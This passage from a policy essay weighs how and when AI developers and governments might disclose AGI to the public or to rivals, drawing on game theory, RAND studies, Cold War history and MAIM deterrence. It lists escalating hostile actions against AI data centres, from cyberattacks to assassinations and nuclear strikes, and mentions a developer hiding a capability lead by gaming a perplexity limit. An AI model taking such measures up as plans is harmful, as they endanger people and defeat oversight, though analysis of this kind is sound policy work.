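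The two companies have moved furthest towards Kokotajlo's proposals on internal scores, and much less on access. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. OpenAI has announced some form of the same arrangement, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. These evaluators might see more than Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would, but there will presumably be far fewer of them.

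Auditors are needed because outsiders cannot otherwise check what a company reports. When Anthropic said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The blogger still believed there had been some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its share prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. That risk gives a listed company some reason to be honest, but an accurate number can still mislead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity. They were worried about companies evading a limit, but a developer could also hide a lead with a subtler version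 of the same trick. Auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch it.

Current law adds little to what the public learns about internal models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a duty to report them. The largest developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public may never see them, and they need not contain test scores. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the market.

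California's law also covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in a single training run, and often far less, according to 机器之心. The law also counts later rounds of training, so his remark doesn't settle which models the law covers. But a company could plausibly have a very capable internal model that the law doesn't cover.

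### How regular reports would change an announcement

If a developer published its best internal scores every month, a rival's information would never be much more than a month old, and the words "we have AGI" would add little to what the rival already knew. Regular reports would also let outsiders check OpenAI's view, reported by The Decoder, that AGI is arriving gradually.

The first report in a series can itself shock people. OpenAI's November figures showed an acceleration that had begun around February, so outsiders learned of about nine months of it at once, although they had already been using some of the models. A developer can avoid this by starting to report early, while its results are still unremarkable.

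Reports can also calm people. Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than well-known forecasts projected. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Such findings would give a government that feared a large, hidden American lead some reason to relax.

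Abilities can still jump suddenly along a smooth curve. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 pace, the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months. A foreign defence ministry could therefore estimate when to expect new abilities, but not which ones.

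A state that would attack a rival on the verge of a decisive lead could extrapolate from the rival's published progress and attack before any announcement. But the same warning would give it time to negotiate or strengthen its own defences, which an overnight announcement would not. A developer that had reported every quarter for two years would also find it hard to stop, because rivals would take a missing report as a sign that it had something to hide.

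## The case for telling rival governments first

Published test scores show a rival how capable a system is but not what its owner means to do with it, which matters at least as much to a government afraid of falling behind. Before the news is public, the leading state could therefore tell the rival's leaders privately and promise limits on how it will use the system.

Writers on AGI and war have mostly asked how a leading state could reassure its rivals, and have said little about when it should tell them that it is ahead. But the case for telling rivals before the public is easy to make. Leaders who learn of a breakthrough from the news have to respond while their generals, voters and investors are watching, and the announcement may be boastful. A few days' warning would let them ask questions before responding.

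### What the rival has to believe

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed study of such promises. It uses *restraint* to mean a strategy in which the United States decides not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it gains AI that would make this easy. Patell and Guest call threatening their survival in this way "trampling". Restraint in this sense doesn't require the United States to slow down or share its lead.

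An adversary would fear being trampled only if it believed that AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample rivals. Patell and Guest point out that doubt about any of these reduces the fear, so partial reassurance might be enough to prevent a war.

But a private notice also removes some of that doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 20% chance that the United States is on course for one if it is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would trample China if it got one. Multiplied together, these give a 5% chance of being trampled. If an American envoy then tells them that AGI exists, and they raise the 20% to 80%, the overall chance rises to 20%. To bring it back to 5%, the envoy's assurances would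 have to lower their estimate of the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage to trample China from 50% to 12.5%.

A notice with weak assurances could therefore frighten the rival more than silence would. If the rival's spies had already found the programme, the middle figure would be 80% before the envoy arrived, and even weak assurances would help.

The promise would also have to come from a government. OpenAI cannot promise what the Pentagon will do, and foreign officials may not see much difference between the two. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

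### Why the promise is hard to believe

An aggressive state would make the same promise as a restrained one, because both want to avoid an attack. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk", and Patell and Guest give private diplomatic assurances as a standard example. The usual remedy is to tie the promise to some loss for the state, but whether that works depends on when the state bears the loss.

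Their appendix shows this with a simple game. A state about to gain a decisive advantage is either restrained or aggressive, and only that state knows which. It sends a signal, and its rival then chooses whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the state gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. A restrained state gains nothing from exploiting it.

In an example with invented numbers, each side would lose 30 in a war, and an aggressive state would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage. The state can avert the war with a gesture of goodwill that means giving up 20. An aggressive state would make the gesture, exploit its advantage later and end up with 80. A restrained state would also make it, because losing 20 is better than losing 30. Since both would make the gesture, the rival can't learn from it which kind of state it faces.

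Now suppose the state faces a penalty only if it breaks its promise. With a penalty of 20, an aggressive state still gains 80 by cheating. Once the penalty reaches 100, the rival still can't tell which kind of state it faces, but it no longer needs to, because even an aggressive state gains nothing by cheating.

Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Their judgement |
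|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Losing its reputation after a public vow | Can work, but the loss is probably too small |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | Same weakness |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund for good behaviour | Handing assets to a third party | Among the more promising, but almost untried |

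Even a penalty of the right kind may be too small by the time it applies. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem. If AGI made the United States several times richer, a fine that would hurt today might look trivial, and so might the anger of other countries. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they gained from it.

Their *type shift* problem is that intentions change. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or may want different things once they can dominate everyone else. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Donald Trump told Xi Jinping in November 2026 that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has about two years left in office, so a Chinese planner would reasonably worry that the assurance won't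 outlast his presidency.

### Limits that would outlast the promise

The United States could soon take several measures, mostly institutional. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could audit its own use of AI, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. Patell and Guest think any one of these measures would probably be inadequate, but several together might be enough.

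The details could easily make them ineffective. A war powers bill from 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as one in which members of the armed forces fight for more than a week. A strike that machines carried out in an afternoon would arguably not count. The law already lets a president limit advance notice of covert action to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances.

The strongest reassurance would be what Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*, a step that makes trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, American AI systems might refuse to design certain weapons no matter who asked. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a system that refused might still do ordinary research that somebody else turned into a weapon, or help build a successor that lacked the limit. An irreversible guarantee would also be dangerous, because developers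 need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

The rival would then have to check that the systems it knows about have the promised limits and that there are no others. The second claim is much harder to prove, since it might require outsiders to track most of the large computing sites in the country. A government also can't credibly offer this guarantee while it runs a hidden programme.

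Patell and Guest also consider measures that they admit are speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, although it would have a motive to learn how to fool them. It could arrange for some of its key assets to lock automatically after an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and far from obvious that it should.

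They acknowledge that restraint will probably not be enough when an adversary is confident both that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use it. They expect real governments to be much less certain, which makes the task easier. That expectation is reasonable for the years before AGI, but less reasonable for the week in which an American envoy tells Beijing that AGI exists, because the envoy's purpose is to remove the uncertainty that the argument relies on.

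### Safety without trust

Some analysts at RAND want stability to depend less on promises. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China start by formally committing not to attack each other's AI programmes. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He sees them as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

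His plan relies mainly on resilience. Each side would disperse and harden its computing sites, keep up in AI, watch the other closely and preserve its ability to retaliate, so that neither could expect to get away with an attack. He worries little about sudden domination because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps. If he is right, regular contact with Beijing would do more good than a dramatic message, since no single day would call for one.

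Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reach a similar position from Cold War history. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is for the country to avoid disaster however the race goes and to keep its long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

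A state that can absorb an attack can more safely tell a rival more in private, because the rival would gain less from striking. If the rival's defences were equally strong, it would also have less to fear from the news. But Beijing might see an American shield against Chinese retaliation as preparation for a first strike.

### The danger of not knowing

In a 2025 volume written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. States then know that something powerful is coming, but not how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend. States tend to assume the worst, which makes a preventive attack more tempting. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

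She would shorten the ambiguous period by developing AGI quickly and letting rivals follow progress through test results and the scale of computing. She also hopes AGI would help by letting governments simulate how a crisis might unfold. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies that speed is dangerous because competitors in a hurry neglect safety.

Even if one rejects Kreps's case for speed, the rest of her argument implies that a developer that hides AGI keeps its rivals in the ambiguous period that it has already left. She admits, however, that a state may lose ground if it is open while its rival is secretive.

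Her nuclear comparison also shows that knowing a weapon exists resolves little between rivals. Everybody knew about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, yet the Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had one. It remained unclear how many bombs each side had or would soon have, and when it would use them.

### What Truman told Stalin

The United States once gave a rival private notice of a decisive new weapon. On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first atomic test, President Harry Truman walked over to Joseph Stalin at the end of a session of the Potsdam conference. Truman wrote in his memoirs that he "casually mentioned" that the United States had "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". He did not say it was atomic. Truman recalled Stalin saying only that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

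Stalin already knew about the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had been passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union had its own programme under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled that Stalin told his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about the conversation afterwards, and that Molotov said they would have to get Kurchatov to speed things up. Winston Churchill, who had watched from a few yards away, was sure that Stalin had no idea how important the news was.

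Truman's vagueness let him say later that he had told his ally before using the bomb, and it helped him avoid questions about how the bomb worked or who would control it. But Stalin already knew what Truman was withholding, and the vague statement offered him no reassurance. In June, a committee advising Truman had recommended saying more: that the United States expected to use the weapon against Japan, and that it hoped for later talks on making it an aid to peace. Truman left out the talks, the only part about intentions after the war.

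A fuller statement would probably not have changed much, since Stalin was already building a bomb and had his own reasons to distrust the Americans. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he gave the programme sweeping new powers, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Truman's conversation with Stalin does show how a notice can go wrong when the sender doesn't know what the recipient knows. Stalin could compare Truman's sentence with his spies' reports and see how much his ally was still keeping from him. But one conversation between wartime allies can't show that franker notice would prevent an arms race.

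### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Since September 2026 the United States and China have had a place where such a conversation could in principle happen. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue and a separate communication channel. According to the official texts from both governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and the channel is for "incidents". The American text uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses AI.

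Neither arrangement, as published, obliges anyone to give notice of a capability. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. But a laboratory quietly reaching AGI would not be an incident in any ordinary sense. The dialogue is broad enough for AGI to come up. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but a government can explain how it tests models without revealing the results.

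Even the word "incident" is unclear. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. All his examples are things that have already gone wrong. A better model for advance notice is the 1988 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union told each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to report, before a developer used a model widely, that the model had passed a named threshold.

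After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech portal Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. By Patell and Guest's standards, this is still cheap talk, though repeated talk can at least show whether intentions are changing.

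By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working or that the dialogue had met separately. Military contacts have gone further. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington at the start of November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the official in that headline, said on 1 December that the United States was not seeking regime change in China either, and that it insists on "a favorable balance of power" in the region.

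Chinese officials have their own view of what would reassure them. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in September that a fair relationship meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times. If Washington notified Beijing of AGI, Chinese officials would learn that the United States might be about to gain such an advantage. Actions can also undercut assurances. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

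### Leaks and head starts

A private notice may leak, or the rival government may publish it. The developer would then face the reaction it had hoped to delay, with a foreign government giving its account first. It can limit the damage by preparing a public statement before it sends the notice and releasing the statement as soon as the news gets out. This works if the developer planned to go public within days, but one that wanted years of secrecy should not tell its main rival at all.

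Talks can reveal information unintentionally. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials say AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably learn from the talks too. Patell and Guest find a similar risk in some of their own measures. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules on AI-derived weapons, other countries might infer that such weapons were coming. They think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because a rule change is only weak evidence of a breakthrough. That reasoning doesn't apply to a notice stating that AGI exists, because the notice would be strong evidence.

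The notice may also give the rival time to act. How much this matters depends on what the sender would otherwise have done. A private message on Monday gives the rival four more days than a public announcement on Friday, which is little time to plan a war but might be enough to launch sabotage it had already prepared. If the sender would otherwise have stayed silent, the message could give the rival extra months.

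Shortening the interval makes sabotage harder, but it also leaves the rival no time to check anything. Inspectors can't confirm in four days that a country has no secret data centres. The checking, the hardening of computing sites and the limits on use would therefore have to come before a government had AGI to report. If it started offering reassurance only on that day, its rival would have to take almost all of it on trust. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a related point about the planned incident line, arguing that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first crisis.

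## How rivals might respond

The mildest response for a government that hears of a foreign AGI, whether from an envoy or from the news, is to disbelieve it. The government can also speed up its own programme, spy on the developer, sabotage its work or attack it openly. It can do several of these at once, and it will probably try the easiest ones first.

### From disbelief to missiles

Disbelief is quite likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. Oscar Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. An official with that view might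 take an American announcement of AGI for another sales pitch. His disbelief would spare the developer an attack, but his government would also make no preparations and might panic later when the evidence became undeniable.

If a rival believes the announcement, whether it develops AI faster depends on what kind of race the two states are in. The title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* refers to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. In such a race, both states are already going as fast as they can, so an announcement changes little. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would prefer that both held back and will race only if it expects the other to. An announcement would then matter a great deal, because a government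 that had been holding back would learn that its rival had not.

China looks closer to the second case. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese AI work as it guides Silicon Valley's. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Kokotajlo was too quick to assume that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what a developer publishes.

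AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* points out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI development, and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. Both do so even when the stakes are low, so they wouldn't need an announcement to start. An announcement would mainly change how many people rivals assigned to this work and how soon their leaders asked them to use the access they already had.

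Delaney ranks the hostile actions China might take against American AI, from mild to extreme:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that nobody claims, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on the same kinds of target
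- nuclear explosions high above the United States, to destroy electronics across much of the country

He thinks China becomes much less likely to act with each step down this list.

Missile strikes on data centres have a near precedent in Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens of other targets, including sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms. But Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli campaign against it. Its strikes show that a state already in a conflict may treat data centres as targets, but they don't show that a state would start a war to stop AI.

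### Why states fight when both lose by it

Open war is the hardest of these responses to explain, because it destroys things both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon set out the puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In an example with invented numbers, two states are dividing territory worth 100. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning it all in a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state then expects to get 50 from a war and the weaker expects 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting, so rational states ought to be able to agree on one.

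Fearon thought bargaining might fail for two main reasons. One is *private information*. Each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to misrepresent them to get better terms. If the weaker state wrongly believes it would win 65% of the time, it will hold out for at least 55. The stronger state wants at least 50, so together they demand at least 105 when only 100 is available.

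The other is a *commitment problem*. Suppose everyone knows that the stronger state's chance of winning will rise to 95% next year. It will then be able to demand at least 85, leaving its rival with 15 or less, whereas the rival could expect 30 from fighting now. The stronger state can promise to be generous next year, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it has the power to break it. The rival may therefore choose to fight now, even if the two states agree on all the facts.

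A believable announcement of AGI would ease the problem of private information. The rival would know more about who is stronger, so it would be less likely to stumble into a war it was bound to lose. But the announcement would worsen the commitment problem, which the developer creates by building AGI, because it would alert the rival that the balance of power was about to move against it while there might still be time to act. The limits and penalties that Patell and Guest propose are meant to solve this problem by making the promise hard to break.

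The danger of an announcement therefore depends on its timing. If a state has already turned AGI into military power, it is too late for a rival to prevent it. The most dangerous time to announce a system is when it is nearly ready, or when it works but has not yet been put to use. The forthcoming model in Mitre's Senate testimony was of this kind. Staying silent until the advantage is complete is also dangerous, because rivals would fear that most, and a leak partway through would give them both a motive to attack and proof of the deception.

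Rivals learn less from an announcement than it might seem, because they know that a company seeking investors has a reason to exaggerate what its system can do and a government afraid of attack has a reason to play it down. They can learn little from either a boast or a denial without evidence.

### What the RAND study found

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. They expect such a war when a state foresees a large loss of power that would leave it at a hostile rival's mercy, and also thinks force is a cost-effective way to stop that loss. They wrote the study for RAND, and their framework has four variables:

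1. what the expected shift in the balance of power would be like
2. how well the available kinds of preventive action would work
3. what each kind would cost
4. how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect of extortionate demands once the rival is stronger

An announcement mainly affects the first variable. According to the passages Clark quotes, the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. If AGI spread slowly through an economy and its armed forces, a state that was behind could expect to catch up, and would have less reason to risk an attack. So what a developer says about the pace of change could matter as much as its claim to have AGI. Rivals would be much less frightened to hear that most firms will need years to make use of the AGI than to hear that it is already building its successor,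 even if the system were the same in both cases.

The wording of an announcement can also affect how likely a rival thinks conflict is. A president who told voters that AGI meant permanent American supremacy would be telling Beijing to expect conflict. An announcement has little effect on how exposed the data centres are to attack or how the victim would retaliate.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to military action. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings but makes the comparison about preventive "attacks" rather than preventive "war". Both versions describe only the probability of war as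 low, so they offer little reassurance about the chance of sabotage.

Their four variables suggest why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than a rival without it. The monopolist knows that AGI works and what it can do, while the rival has to guess. If AGI is as useful in war as people fear, the monopolist can also attack more effectively and defend itself better against retaliation, so the rival would be attacking a stronger opponent. But a monopolist may feel secure enough to let a rival develop AGI too, especially if it expects to stay ahead anyway.

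If the finding is right, the first attack after an announcement might come from the announcer's side. An American company that declared AGI would also be telling hawks in Washington that the country had a monopoly to protect, and that Chinese data centres threatened it. The finding also implies a danger to a developer that wrongly believes it is first. Suppose the United States had secretly had AGI for six months when a Chinese company announced its own. The company would expect admiration or disbelief, because it would not know that it had ended an American monopoly.

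Burdette and Demelash used theory to identify the conditions that would push states towards force, then judged how likely those conditions were. There is no record of past AGI races from which to calculate a rate, so "low" could mean a chance of one in twenty or one in a thousand. That difference matters a great deal if a war between nuclear powers could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### How much belief it takes

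A simple example with invented numbers shows how the rival's belief and the odds of a successful attack combine. Suppose a rival has a 0.5 share of world influence today. If the claim of AGI is true and nobody opposes the developer, that share falls to 0.1. An attack lowers the rival's share by 0.15 and prevents the fall with probability *s*. The rival believes the claim with probability *q*.

If the rival does nothing, it expects to lose 0.4 × *q*. If it attacks, it saves a fraction *s* of that expected loss and pays 0.15. So an attack pays only if

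0.4 × *s* × *q* > 0.15.

The table gives the lowest *q* at which a rival would gain more than it loses by attacking. The last column repeats the calculation for a covert operation in which the rival would lose only 0.02, perhaps because nobody could prove who did it.

| Chance that the action works (*s*) | Belief needed for an open attack | Belief needed for cheap sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% | 5% |
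| 75% | 50% | 7% |
| 50% | 75% | 10% |
| 30% | never pays | 17% |

In the middle column, making the claim more credible can provoke an attack. If an attack would work half the time, a rival that gives the claim a 40% chance of being true will leave the developer alone. But if the developer invites foreign scientists in, proves its results and raises the figure to 90%, attacking becomes worthwhile. Being honest to reassure the public could therefore lead a rival to bomb a data centre. A company that bluffed well enough to reach 90% would run the same risk without having AGI.

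I think the last column is more worrying than the middle one for anyone running a data centre, because a rival with almost nothing to lose from sabotage could find it worthwhile on the strength of a rumour. The table slightly overstates this risk, though, because a cyberattack is more likely to delay a programme than to stop it. If an attack had only a one in ten chance of preventing the shift altogether, the rival would need to be at least 50% sure the claim was true for attacking to make sense.

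The developer can lower *s*, the chance that an attack works, by dispersing and hardening its data centres, as Burdette and Demelash recommend. If *s* is below 37.5%, an open attack is not worthwhile for the rival, however firmly it believes the claim.

Accounting for the risk of nuclear war makes an open attack look much worse. If even a perfectly effective attack carried a one in five chance of a war in which the rival lost everything, the level of belief the rival would need to justify attacking would rise from 37.5% to 55%.

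The same calculation can illustrate the finding about monopolies. Suppose a state with AGI holds 0.9 of world influence and expects to fall to 0.5 if a rival catches up, so the possible loss is again 0.4. Suppose also that AGI has reduced what the state would lose by attacking to 0.05 and raised the chance of success to 80%. Attacking is now better than waiting if the state thinks there is more than about a 16% chance that the rival is close.

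This crude model of a government leaves out the option of waiting a month to learn more, which a sensible government would often take. It also treats the rival as one person with one estimate, when real governments contain people who disagree. The model does not address how a government would estimate *q*, or whether a leak would change that estimate more than an official statement would.

### Deterrence by sabotage

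Some strategists hope to use the threat of attack to create stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would not try to get superintelligence alone because they would expect their rivals to sabotage the project. Delaney reads them as claiming both that this is already the situation by default and that governments should try to make it more stable.

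Delaney breaks the first claim into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He is 70% confident that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would act against American AI forcefully enough to delay it by at least six months. If China did act, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months.

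That description seems to understate the chance of a delay, given his own figures. The second step already includes the six-month delay, so the chance of reaching it is 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China both delays the programme and gets the United States to give way. The rest of the 42%, 17 percentage points, covers the worst cases, in which China attacks effectively and the United States presses on or hits back. These are one researcher's estimates, but they suggest that even someone who finds the logic of MAIM fairly persuasive should expect the deterrent to fail quite often.

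One of the main objections to MAIM that Delaney records is that there is no clear line at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could add computing power a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. A formal declaration of AGI would provide that moment. The line would be arbitrary, but everyone would see the United States cross it, and a Chinese government that had threatened sabotage would have to act or look weak. In reply to the objection, Delaney argues that vague lines can deter too, since a Russian pilot doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot him down and is careful anyway.

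A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide. Delaney says that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to have to back down afterwards, it might do best not to race, or at least not to race visibly. But deterrence works only if rivals can see what they are meant to deter. He suggests that supporters of MAIM might even want American laboratories to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, which is almost the reverse of what Aschenbrenner wanted. Other countries could then watch the laboratories' progress and disrupt it without missiles.

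Katzke and Futerman use similar reasoning to argue against racing at all. They start from two assumptions used to justify racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Such a state would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might try a limited cyber or conventional attack, hoping that the victim would not respond with nuclear weapons. Having this option could make war more likely, because it looks safer to the attacker.

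In their view, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its adversaries don't understand what superintelligence means, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. They think the project would probably be too large to keep secret. An announcement would rule out the first two conditions. Adversaries would still think they could win only if the announced lead was small, so a developer trying not to provoke an attack might do well to stress how close its competitors are.

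Their argument depends on assumptions that they borrow from the people they are criticising and do not defend. It is also about superintelligence. They accept that AGI might strengthen a state gradually, as it spread through the economy, in which case being first need not be decisive. So their case for an attack applies to an announcement of AGI mostly if rivals see AGI as the last step before superintelligence. The attack would have to come before superintelligence existed, and a frightened government might take a claim of AGI to mean that little time was left.

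### Reasons to doubt an attack

RAND analysts have been among the sharpest critics of MAIM. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the proposal, and AI Frontiers quotes them as calling threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers replies that they have mistaken self-defence for aggression, because a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. This ethical dispute doesn't settle whether a government would carry out sabotage. Mazarr offers his plan for restraint and resilience as an alternative to MAIM.

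Rendall and colleagues give practical reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. It might not be able to eliminate a rival's AI programme. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would work. Bombing data centres might, but the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over something as outwardly harmless as a company training software.

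AGI might also be less decisive than its owner hopes. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 essay in which the war theorist Fearon argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Delaney points out that a country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to block every missile launcher with tiny drones would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads ready to fire. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that armies at war adapt quickly, so even a perfect intelligence would not win easily. If policymakers accepted these arguments, they would have less reason to hurry or to keep secrets.

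In the invented example, a rival that kept a working nuclear deterrent might fall from 0.5 to 0.3 instead of 0.1. Even a perfectly effective attack would then be worthwhile only if the rival were at least 75% sure the claim was true, and an attack that worked half the time would never be worthwhile.

Rendall and colleagues do not rule out war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a real risk of nuclear war over Soviet weapons. Rendall and colleagues think a state might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. By that standard, the figures Anthropic now publishes on how much of its research Claude leads could alarm Beijing more than any use of the word AGI. Rendall and colleagues also worry that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

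Such a crisis is easier to imagine over Taiwan, which China claims and which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney notes that strikes on American AI sites would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over the island, which fits what Iran did in March. Announcing AGI in a calm month would probably lead to more spying and spending, and perhaps some deniable sabotage. It could be far more dangerous during a blockade of Taiwan, so a developer choosing a date should consider tensions in the Taiwan Strait as well as its own test results.

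### War games and the record so far

The RAND exercises by Predd and colleagues come close to testing an announcement of AGI. In six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, participants advised the US president. In the first turn, they received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

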